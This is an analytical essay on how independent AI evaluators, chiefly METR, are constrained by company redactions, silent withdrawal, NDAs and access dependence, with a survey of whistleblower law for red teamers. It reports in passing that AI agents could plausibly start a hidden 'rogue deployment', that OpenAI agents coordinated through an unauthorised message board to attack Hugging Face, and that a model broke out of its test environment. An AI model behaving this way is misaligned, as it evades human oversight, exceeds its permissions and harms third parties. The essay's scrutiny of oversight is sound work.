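In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), they judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

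The next review was more critical. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 included a section on automated research and development, the danger that AI systems take over the work of improving AI and cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about this risk. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. METR then published both reviews, each with an appendix explaining how they differed.

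METR had no specific redactions to comment on this time, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but the assessment still relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. Counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness because a company that leaves sensitive material out of a report from the start has nothing to redact later.

### The silent exit

In the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR assessed several companies at once for the first time, and none of them could veto the report. METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although they couldn't have made it very robust.

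But the companies could also keep findings from the public by withdrawing. METR let each company leave the project silently at any point before that company approved the use of its non-public information. By then METR had written a private report for each participant, so a company could have read an alarming report about itself and left without METR announcing that it had ever taken part.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. A silent exit hides far more than a redaction because it removes the conclusion about a company as well as the evidence, and leaves no visible gap. METR let companies leave silently because its work depends on good relationships with them. This may have been a sensible concession for a first attempt, since a company that feared being named as a dropout might have refused to start.

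METR said that nothing else important was missing, but it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts. It also set what it called a relatively high bar for disputing a redaction.

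METR left some material out of its report before the companies reviewed it. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, so this alone isn't worrying. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though a regulator would want to know which company was doing worst. No redaction statement would reveal that omission, because no company had to ask for it. METR deserves credit for disclosing the omission, and it stands by the report's conclusions.

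### From June to October 2026

In June, OpenAI kept its right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that summer, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the post's conclusions except where explicitly noted. As with the *Frontier Risk Report*, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment of what is important.

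In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether misaligned models could do serious damage in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but did not change its conclusions.

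This result is limited evidence of openness because METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight". They had started it before Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic had less reason to cut material from a review of one document than from a report based on months of internal data.

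### The November assessment

METR published that larger report on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, it had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company provided data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and METR interviewed staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not get to try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

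Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI was now responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. The team was uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had no veto over the report but could redact any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

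METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that the table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, but readers knew there were large gaps and had some idea where they were.

The evidence METR could publish was much less decisive. A large part of it was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative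 assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1, outsiders could reasonably ignore the change, but at a factor of 2.9, a year's progress would take about four months. METR thought the true figure was around 2, based on evidence that readers can't see, and acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

AI research might stop accelerating if it hit a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers therefore have to take the finding on trust, although it is very important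 for judging whether research would keep accelerating after its pace doubled.

Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have read the same charts differently. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but the redactions prevented anyone without access from giving one.

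### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work also revealed that Anthropic was less sure about how much AI was speeding up its research in the private version of its own *Risk Report* (2026) than in the public one. In August, the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

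According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 is separate from METR's later estimate of how fast the models were improving, which used different evidence.

Anthropic's public sentence accurately reflected its central estimate. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a factor of 1.4 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed 2. Anthropic could have avoided this impression by writing "about 2, and possibly more", without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

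The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the larger assessment. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had the same publication terms for this review and said it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

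Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement on a point where the company had an obvious interest in being right, so it was not using its redaction right to silence its critics. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal blog post, which Mowshowitz quotes, saying that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been passed. But readers of the August report did not see the disagreement until November, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

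### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade, challenged the redactions in a letter to Anthropic's Pip White on 27 November. He gave the company a week to supply the full report or explain the cuts "redaction by redaction", as Faisal (2026) puts it in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

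White (2026) did neither in her reply of 4 December. She said all the redactions were made for one reason, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. She also accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

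Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, had made much the same concession in November. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a better argument than a plain appeal to trade secrets. If METR's evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it could help every competitor speed up too, and Dario Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from keeping its methods secret. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

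The argument is much weaker against a request to read the report privately. Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply sent the same day, which asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a committee that had to judge the risks to the country. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

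Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak, or that agreeing to one legislature's request would invite many more. White made neither argument in the letter. Anthropic has already trusted METR's staff with the evidence, so it evidently thinks some outsiders can keep a secret. However, it can choose METR's staff in a way that it can't choose MPs, and it can end the arrangement if it is unhappy.

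Mowshowitz supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He wished there had been fewer redactions but would accept them if that was the only way to get the report. That is a fair view of the deal METR made, but the deal still leaves lawmakers dependent on a company's consent to see evidence that the company itself calls serious.

### Missing conclusions and missing evidence

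The table compares the reports on which METR has described a company's control over METR's own text.

| METR's report | What the company could do | What it removed | METR on its conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI could refuse approval | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts and context about an interim report | No effect |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Each company could redact or anonymise its information, or leave silently | Some supporting details | Nothing important missing except where noted |
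| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact | Any important removals noted in the text | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact | Nothing | Unchanged |
| AI research speed-up, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Main conclusions published, but much of their support missing |
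| Review of Anthropic's section on automated R&D, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Important removals described in the text | Conclusions published, including a disagreement with Anthropic |

Anthropic's formal power over a report didn't predict how much it cut. It removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but removed the most from a report it couldn't stop. The difference seems to come mostly from how much access the evaluators had. METR's November report drew on training data and internal forecasts, which Anthropic had strong reasons to protect and METR needed to reach its conclusions. An evaluator with less access would have had fewer redactions to disclose, but also much less to tell the public.

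None of these statements describes a company forcing METR to drop a main conclusion. This is good evidence that none was removed from the November reports, because METR had an explicit right to disclose that its findings there depended on missing material. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5, because OpenAI had to approve the post in which METR discussed its independence. A company with that power could in principle block both a conclusion and any mention of its removal. METR's statement that the cuts had no effect makes this unlikely for GPT-5, unless METR was willing to mislead its readers.

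METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. These are decent reasons to believe METR when it says a removal was unimportant, but they don't let anyone else check whether it was.

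The harm done by withholding evidence depends on what the evidence supports. METR's *Updates* records that in October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The public could learn that the weaknesses were serious without getting instructions for exploiting them, and OpenAI could fix them whether or not readers saw the details. The uncertainty about Anthropic's research speed, however, can shrink only if more people examine the evidence.

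METR's experience covers a limited part of outside testing. Twelve of the 15 model evaluations it lists involved a partnership with a developer, and all 12 tested OpenAI or Anthropic models. For GPT-5, OpenAI also arranged outside tests of scheming, offensive hacking and whether the model could plan laboratory work. METR can't confirm what OpenAI removed from other evaluators' reports on those subjects. Apollo Research's two planned reports from inside OpenAI should be a useful comparison.

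## Do testers hold back more than their agreements require?

When a company cuts a passage from one of METR's reports, METR can usually tell readers that something is missing, but readers can't tell when a tester has decided not to write a passage. The only ways to find evidence of this are to ask testers about it or to see what they say once their agreements loosen, and there is little evidence of either kind.

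### Researchers who had signed no NDA

The best-known account of self-censorship in AI testing is about people who had made no promise of secrecy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes outsiders who test models already on sale. They had agreed only to the companies' terms of service, but at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere those terms prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks. A company could close an account without giving a reason. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest.

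Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most. It repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found a "visual plagiarism problem". It also changed its terms to warn anyone whose copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Longpre and colleagues called the results chilling effects, meaning that fear of the consequences discouraged useful research. Many researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first, then copied their methods. They had an incentive to study milder problems, such as harmful text rather than harmful images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts or published late, especially when the findings were sensitive.

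These observations came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who were also campaigning for better protection. The authors admitted the sample was skewed because it left out anyone who had been too worried to start testing. The paper is therefore decent evidence that chilling effects existed in early 2024, but it can't show how common they were.

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour, a promise that shields good-faith testers, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper describes the scope as ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid outsiders for jailbreaks. OpenAI's biology bounties let participants try attacks without worrying about losing their accounts, but required them to sign a broad NDA that kept the results confidential.

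Complaints continued after 2024. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of many prominent AI tools still prohibited or discouraged research on their weaknesses, and developers had told some researchers to redact parts of their findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) repeats the warning that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, but it cites Longpre and colleagues for this rather than new data.

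Recent interviews with red teamers don't settle whether testers hold back more than their agreements require, because they were mostly about other topics. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China about their daily work and the organisational obstacles to it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, used 26 interviews and three public events to examine how people are adapting red teaming to generative AI. The 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) discussed datasets and articles they had already released, so they had evidently been able to publish.

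A study that did focus on confidentiality would have trouble recruiting, since the testers most worried about their NDAs would be the most likely to decline. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for an academic workshop, criticized these agreements for often making red teaming opaque.

### Unclear limits

A tester who can't tell exactly what an agreement prohibits has good reason to say much less than it allows. OpenAI's published clauses appear to contradict each other, and two of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News wanted anonymity even though their remarks were mostly harmless. Other workers sign broad agreements too; Hrdy and Seaman found in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that confidentiality agreements in employment almost always cover more than trade secrets.

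NDAs can make testers wary even of talking about stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes that red teamers from different companies meet to discuss how it feels to spend their working hours imitating abusers and criminals. Their feelings aren't company secrets, but NDAs typically cover the attacks that caused them, so a cautious tester might find it easier not to go.

The best measurements of how NDAs affect speech come from ordinary workplaces. During the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois prohibited employers from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr examined millions of reviews that workers wrote about their employers on Glassdoor. They checked whether the content changed more in industries where NDAs are common after the laws changed.

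It did. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

- The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section for a job's disadvantages got about 8% longer, while the section for its advantages stayed the same length.
- Reviewers became less likely to hide details of their identity.

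Much of this may be ordinary compliance. The law lifted a ban, and workers then said what had been forbidden. Evidence of over-compliance would have to involve speech that the old agreements couldn't forbid.

Some workers have probably kept quiet about things they were always free to report. An NDA generally can't stop a US worker from reporting illegal conduct to a federal agency, and this was true even before the state laws limiting NDAs. Yet Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, an earlier version of the study, found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose after those laws passed. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which limits on NDAs led to many more workplace safety inspections started by whistleblowers.

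Another explanation is that #MeToo itself encouraged people to complain, and comparing states or industries may not remove all of that effect. The new laws may also have taught workers about rights they already had, but that would mean the workers had misunderstood their agreements, which is the mechanism this section examines.

NDAs also seem to affect what reaches journalists. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, compared companies in states that had weakened NDAs with companies elsewhere. The affected companies got significantly more press coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and the articles became more negative. The increase was mostly at companies with large workforces and a lot of media attention. Holstead and colleagues infer from the articles that employees were sharing more bad news, but they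 didn't observe what employees told journalists.

Applying these percentages to AI testers would be a mistake. Testers may be more cautious than Glassdoor reviewers, because a system card may name every tester, while a reviewer can remain anonymous among thousands of colleagues. On the other hand, someone who spent 20 hours asking a model about chemistry has much less reason to speak out than someone whose manager harassed them.

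### The cost of finding out

A lawyer could clear up some of the uncertainty, but the fee is high compared with what a tester earns. GPT-4's testers mostly got about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. If a tester wants to publish an article about the experience, a lawyer who charges $500 an hour might need four hours to read the contract, check the draft and write to the company. That would cost $2,000, as much as the tester earned in 20 hours, and the lawyer may only be able to say that a court would probably side with the tester.

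Publishing the article would mainly benefit other people, while the tester would pay for the advice and take the remaining risk. A tester who says nothing avoids both. An organisation such as METR can negotiate terms once and use them for several reports, so this problem mostly affects individuals.

The argument's arithmetic seems sound to me, but it isn't backed by any count of testers who gave up on publishing because they couldn't pay a lawyer. There is some evidence that researchers fear lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues reported this worry, and noted that OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking after the newspaper probed the company's model for a copyright case. Most freelance red teamers, unlike the Times, couldn't afford to answer such an accusation in court.

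### Who becomes a tester

Some testers may stay silent without feeling any pressure, because the people who would have objected never joined. When OpenAI advertised its Red Teaming Network, it warned of indefinite confidentiality, which would have put off people unwilling to accept it. The company also chose among its applicants. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research access programs, while researchers without connections might never hear back.

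A company can end up with docile testers without looking for them. If its staff invite people they know and trust, those people will tend to trust the company in return. Some of the silence also has an innocent explanation, since an expert on nerve agents, for example, may not be interested in when a software company launches its products.

The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence for unclear limits. Researchers' impressions don't establish that the rejected applicants would have been more outspoken, and only the companies have the lists of applicants. Nathan Labenz's case fits the theory, since he was a customer who asked to join GPT-4's red team and became its most troublesome member. But he is only one person, and OpenAI did let him in.

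### The next invitation

Testers whose contracts allow them to publish may still hold back because they want to test the next model. The company needs no legal grounds to leave them out, so a right to publish offers little protection against losing access. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, write that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their access.

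The pressure comes from companies' control over outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that such testing typically happens when a company opts in, or commissions and pays for the work. The company may also cut back access partway through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights beforehand, partly so that a developer can't stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding.

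Two critics argued in autumn 2026 that this dependence, along with money and friendship, compromises the best-known evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that it isn't. Gyges wrote that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice", whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands.

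Gyges considered METR's social ties to Anthropic the worst of the problems and the lack of real authority the least. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objected that the companies give METR free access to AI models, which is worth millions of dollars.

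Gyges also points to an indirect financial link between METR and Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

Joe Bak-Coleman makes a similar case against the wider field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and how staff move between the companies, the charities and the members. Bak-Coleman suggests that readers would be suspicious if a charity funded by oil investors paid for the independent inspection of BP and Shell.

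In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's standard, AEF-1, can't stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. The standard's employment question covers whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No." Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025.

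### The evaluators' reply

The evaluators' main answer is that they disclose these ties and publish the conditions they work under. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report. METR (2026) opened its November summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note that the work was unpaid, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text, and that METR had approved the final version. Readers can't tell from the note which sentences changed, but they at least know that Anthropic was involved in the changes.

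METR has also tried to correct exaggerated ideas of its role. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". This answers part of Gyges's complaint, since Dario Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared two days after Gyges's essay, with more than 100 signatories. It says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators should accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. An invitation to test the next model can be such a reward, although no contract would describe it as one.

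Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator any less dependent. Bak-Coleman points out that the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Some readers would, and at present they can't turn to an independent evaluator with the same access.

Evaluators have published things the companies can't have liked. METR published disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026, and Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in between. Apollo complained publicly about its access at OpenAI while its project there was still going on. If evaluators always softened their findings to protect their access, they would not have published any of this.

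These examples count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but they come from organisations that the companies needed. After the promises of September 2026, a company would have embarrassed itself by dropping a well-known evaluator for criticising it, but it could drop an individual red teamer without anyone noticing. Readers also can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator chose to leave out, and METR admits to omitting some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend.

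Researchers could look for softening by comparing an evaluator's reports on models it needed permission to test with its reports on models anyone can use. If the evaluator wrote more harshly about the second group, and differences between the models didn't explain why, the critics would have a much stronger case. METR's record is too small for this comparison because most of the model evaluations it lists involved a partnership with the developer.

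## What protects a tester who speaks despite the agreement?

A tester who breaks an NDA will probably lose access first, because the company can revoke it within minutes without going to court. OpenAI, for example, removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team. A company may also refuse to pay a bounty to a tester who broke the rules, though it would have more trouble withholding fees the tester had already earned.

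Suing takes longer, and the company has to prove more. To win substantial damages for breach of contract, it must prove its losses from the disclosure. That would be hard if a tester said, after launch, "We had four days", but publishing a working attack before launch could cause substantial harm. If the information is a trade secret and the tester disclosed it wilfully and maliciously, US federal law allows extra damages of up to twice the loss, plus the company's legal fees.

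An injunction, which is a court order not to disclose something, may suit the company better. The company can ask for one before an article appears, and a tester who publishes despite the order risks punishment for contempt of court. An injunction is much less useful after publication.

No AI company is publicly known to have sued a red teamer for breaking a testing NDA. AI companies do sue over trade secrets. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer it accused of taking its secrets before joining OpenAI. But a red teamer who complains to a newspaper isn't helping a competitor, and a lawsuit would draw attention to the complaint. Companies may still enforce these NDAs without the public knowing, since a lawyer's letter can silence someone without a court filing, and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration.

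### Reporting to the US authorities

US law mostly protects people who take their concerns to the government, not to the press. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers the widest range of testers, including employees, contractors and unpaid volunteers. It gives them immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

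This immunity blocks claims under trade-secret law, but the company could still sue for breach of contract. US courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting illegal conduct to the government, so the tester would have a good but not guaranteed defence. The bigger difficulty is that the tester must suspect a violation of law, and giving testers only four days isn't generally illegal.

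Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from taking action to impede an individual from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The rule isn't limited to employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million to settle charges that it had impeded clients from going to the SEC. The SEC has also enforced the rule against a privately held company.

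A four-day test could become a securities matter if, for example, the company had told investors that outsiders tested the model for months. The tester could then report the test's actual length to the SEC despite the NDA. But the SEC rule that allows this protects only what the tester tells the SEC, and courts have not let individuals sue under it. The separate federal remedy for retaliation, which can include getting a job back, is for employees.

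### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers or violations, and from punishing those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

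*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But a report that the company broke SB 53 doesn't have to meet that threshold. This could help employees report rushed testing, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report this without showing that it could cause deaths.

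SB 53 does not protect freelance red teamers, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible. Even covered employees are protected only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

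An outside tester has some options in California. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, and the federal trade-secret immunity would apply if the tester suspected a violation. But SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from dropping the tester afterwards. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California also created frameworks in September 2026 for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A state certificate would not by itself release anyone from an NDA.

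New York's general whistleblower law covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nothing illegal has happened. A paid red teamer may therefore be better protected there than in California. But the law protects only reports to a supervisor or a public body, and it doesn't appear to cover unpaid testers.

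### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a violation of law or warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that such a breakout might happen. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee for warning a government body.

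The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former independent contractors. The original bill already covered them, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with extending protection to contractors. The text published by Congress bars employers from retaliating against contractors in the terms of their work, including by blacklisting them. That could help a red teamer who stops getting invitations after making a report.

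However, the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work, which would leave out an unpaid tester such as Labenz. METR pays its own researchers and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, so if OpenAI shut out a METR researcher for warning a senator, it probably would not count as that researcher's employer. A crowdworker has a similar problem, because the vendor pays the wages but the AI company decides who may use the model.

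AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists other gaps in the bill. It wants the bill to follow the model of the SEC's rule and prohibit confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage reporting. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. As drafted, the bill protects reports made through internal and external channels but not an interview with a journalist.

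In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of getting a vote. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

More outsiders are likely to sign confidentiality terms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which works on "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

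### Going public under EU law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some people who go to the press. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to reports of violations of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers people who learn of a violation through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Freelance red teamers and vendors' crowdworkers should therefore qualify, and unpaid testers probably would too.

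A whistleblower can speak publicly if they report to the authorities and the authorities don't take appropriate action, normally within three months. They can go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe the violation poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing. Someone who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking an NDA, provided they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation. The company can't avoid this by having testers waive their rights.

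The disclosure still has to be about a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks. Evidence that a company skipped this testing would clearly be relevant. A complaint that testers had only four days would be weaker on its own, because the 20 business days for testing in the EU's code of practice are only guidance.

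A tester's protection also depends on location. EU countries apply the directive through their own national laws, and a tester in San Francisco whose contract is governed by California law may get no help from it in a California court.

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Law | Contractors? | Unpaid testers? | Speech to the public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
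| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | No, only to the SEC | In force |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | In force |
| New York's whistleblower law | Yes | Apparently not | No | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company pays them | No | No | Proposed |
| EU whistleblower directive, for AI Act violations | Yes | Probably | Yes, under conditions | In force through national laws |

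### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the model. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were testing Sora for free and that OpenAI had to approve their videos before they could share them. They accused the company of using them for publicity.

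OpenAI suspended early access to Sora for all the artists within about three hours of the leak. It said that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. It isn't publicly known to have sued anyone over the leak, and it released Sora about two weeks later.

None of the US laws above was written for a protest like this, in which artists went to the public to complain about unpaid work and publicity, not to report a crime or a safety risk. OpenAI may have chosen not to sue because suing unpaid artists would look terrible, or because a three-hour leak did too little harm to justify a lawsuit. Either way, a future tester can infer little from that choice about what would happen if they published a damaging finding. OpenAI also punished people who had leaked nothing by cutting off every artist, so a tester considering speaking out may have to think about how it would affect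 the others.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

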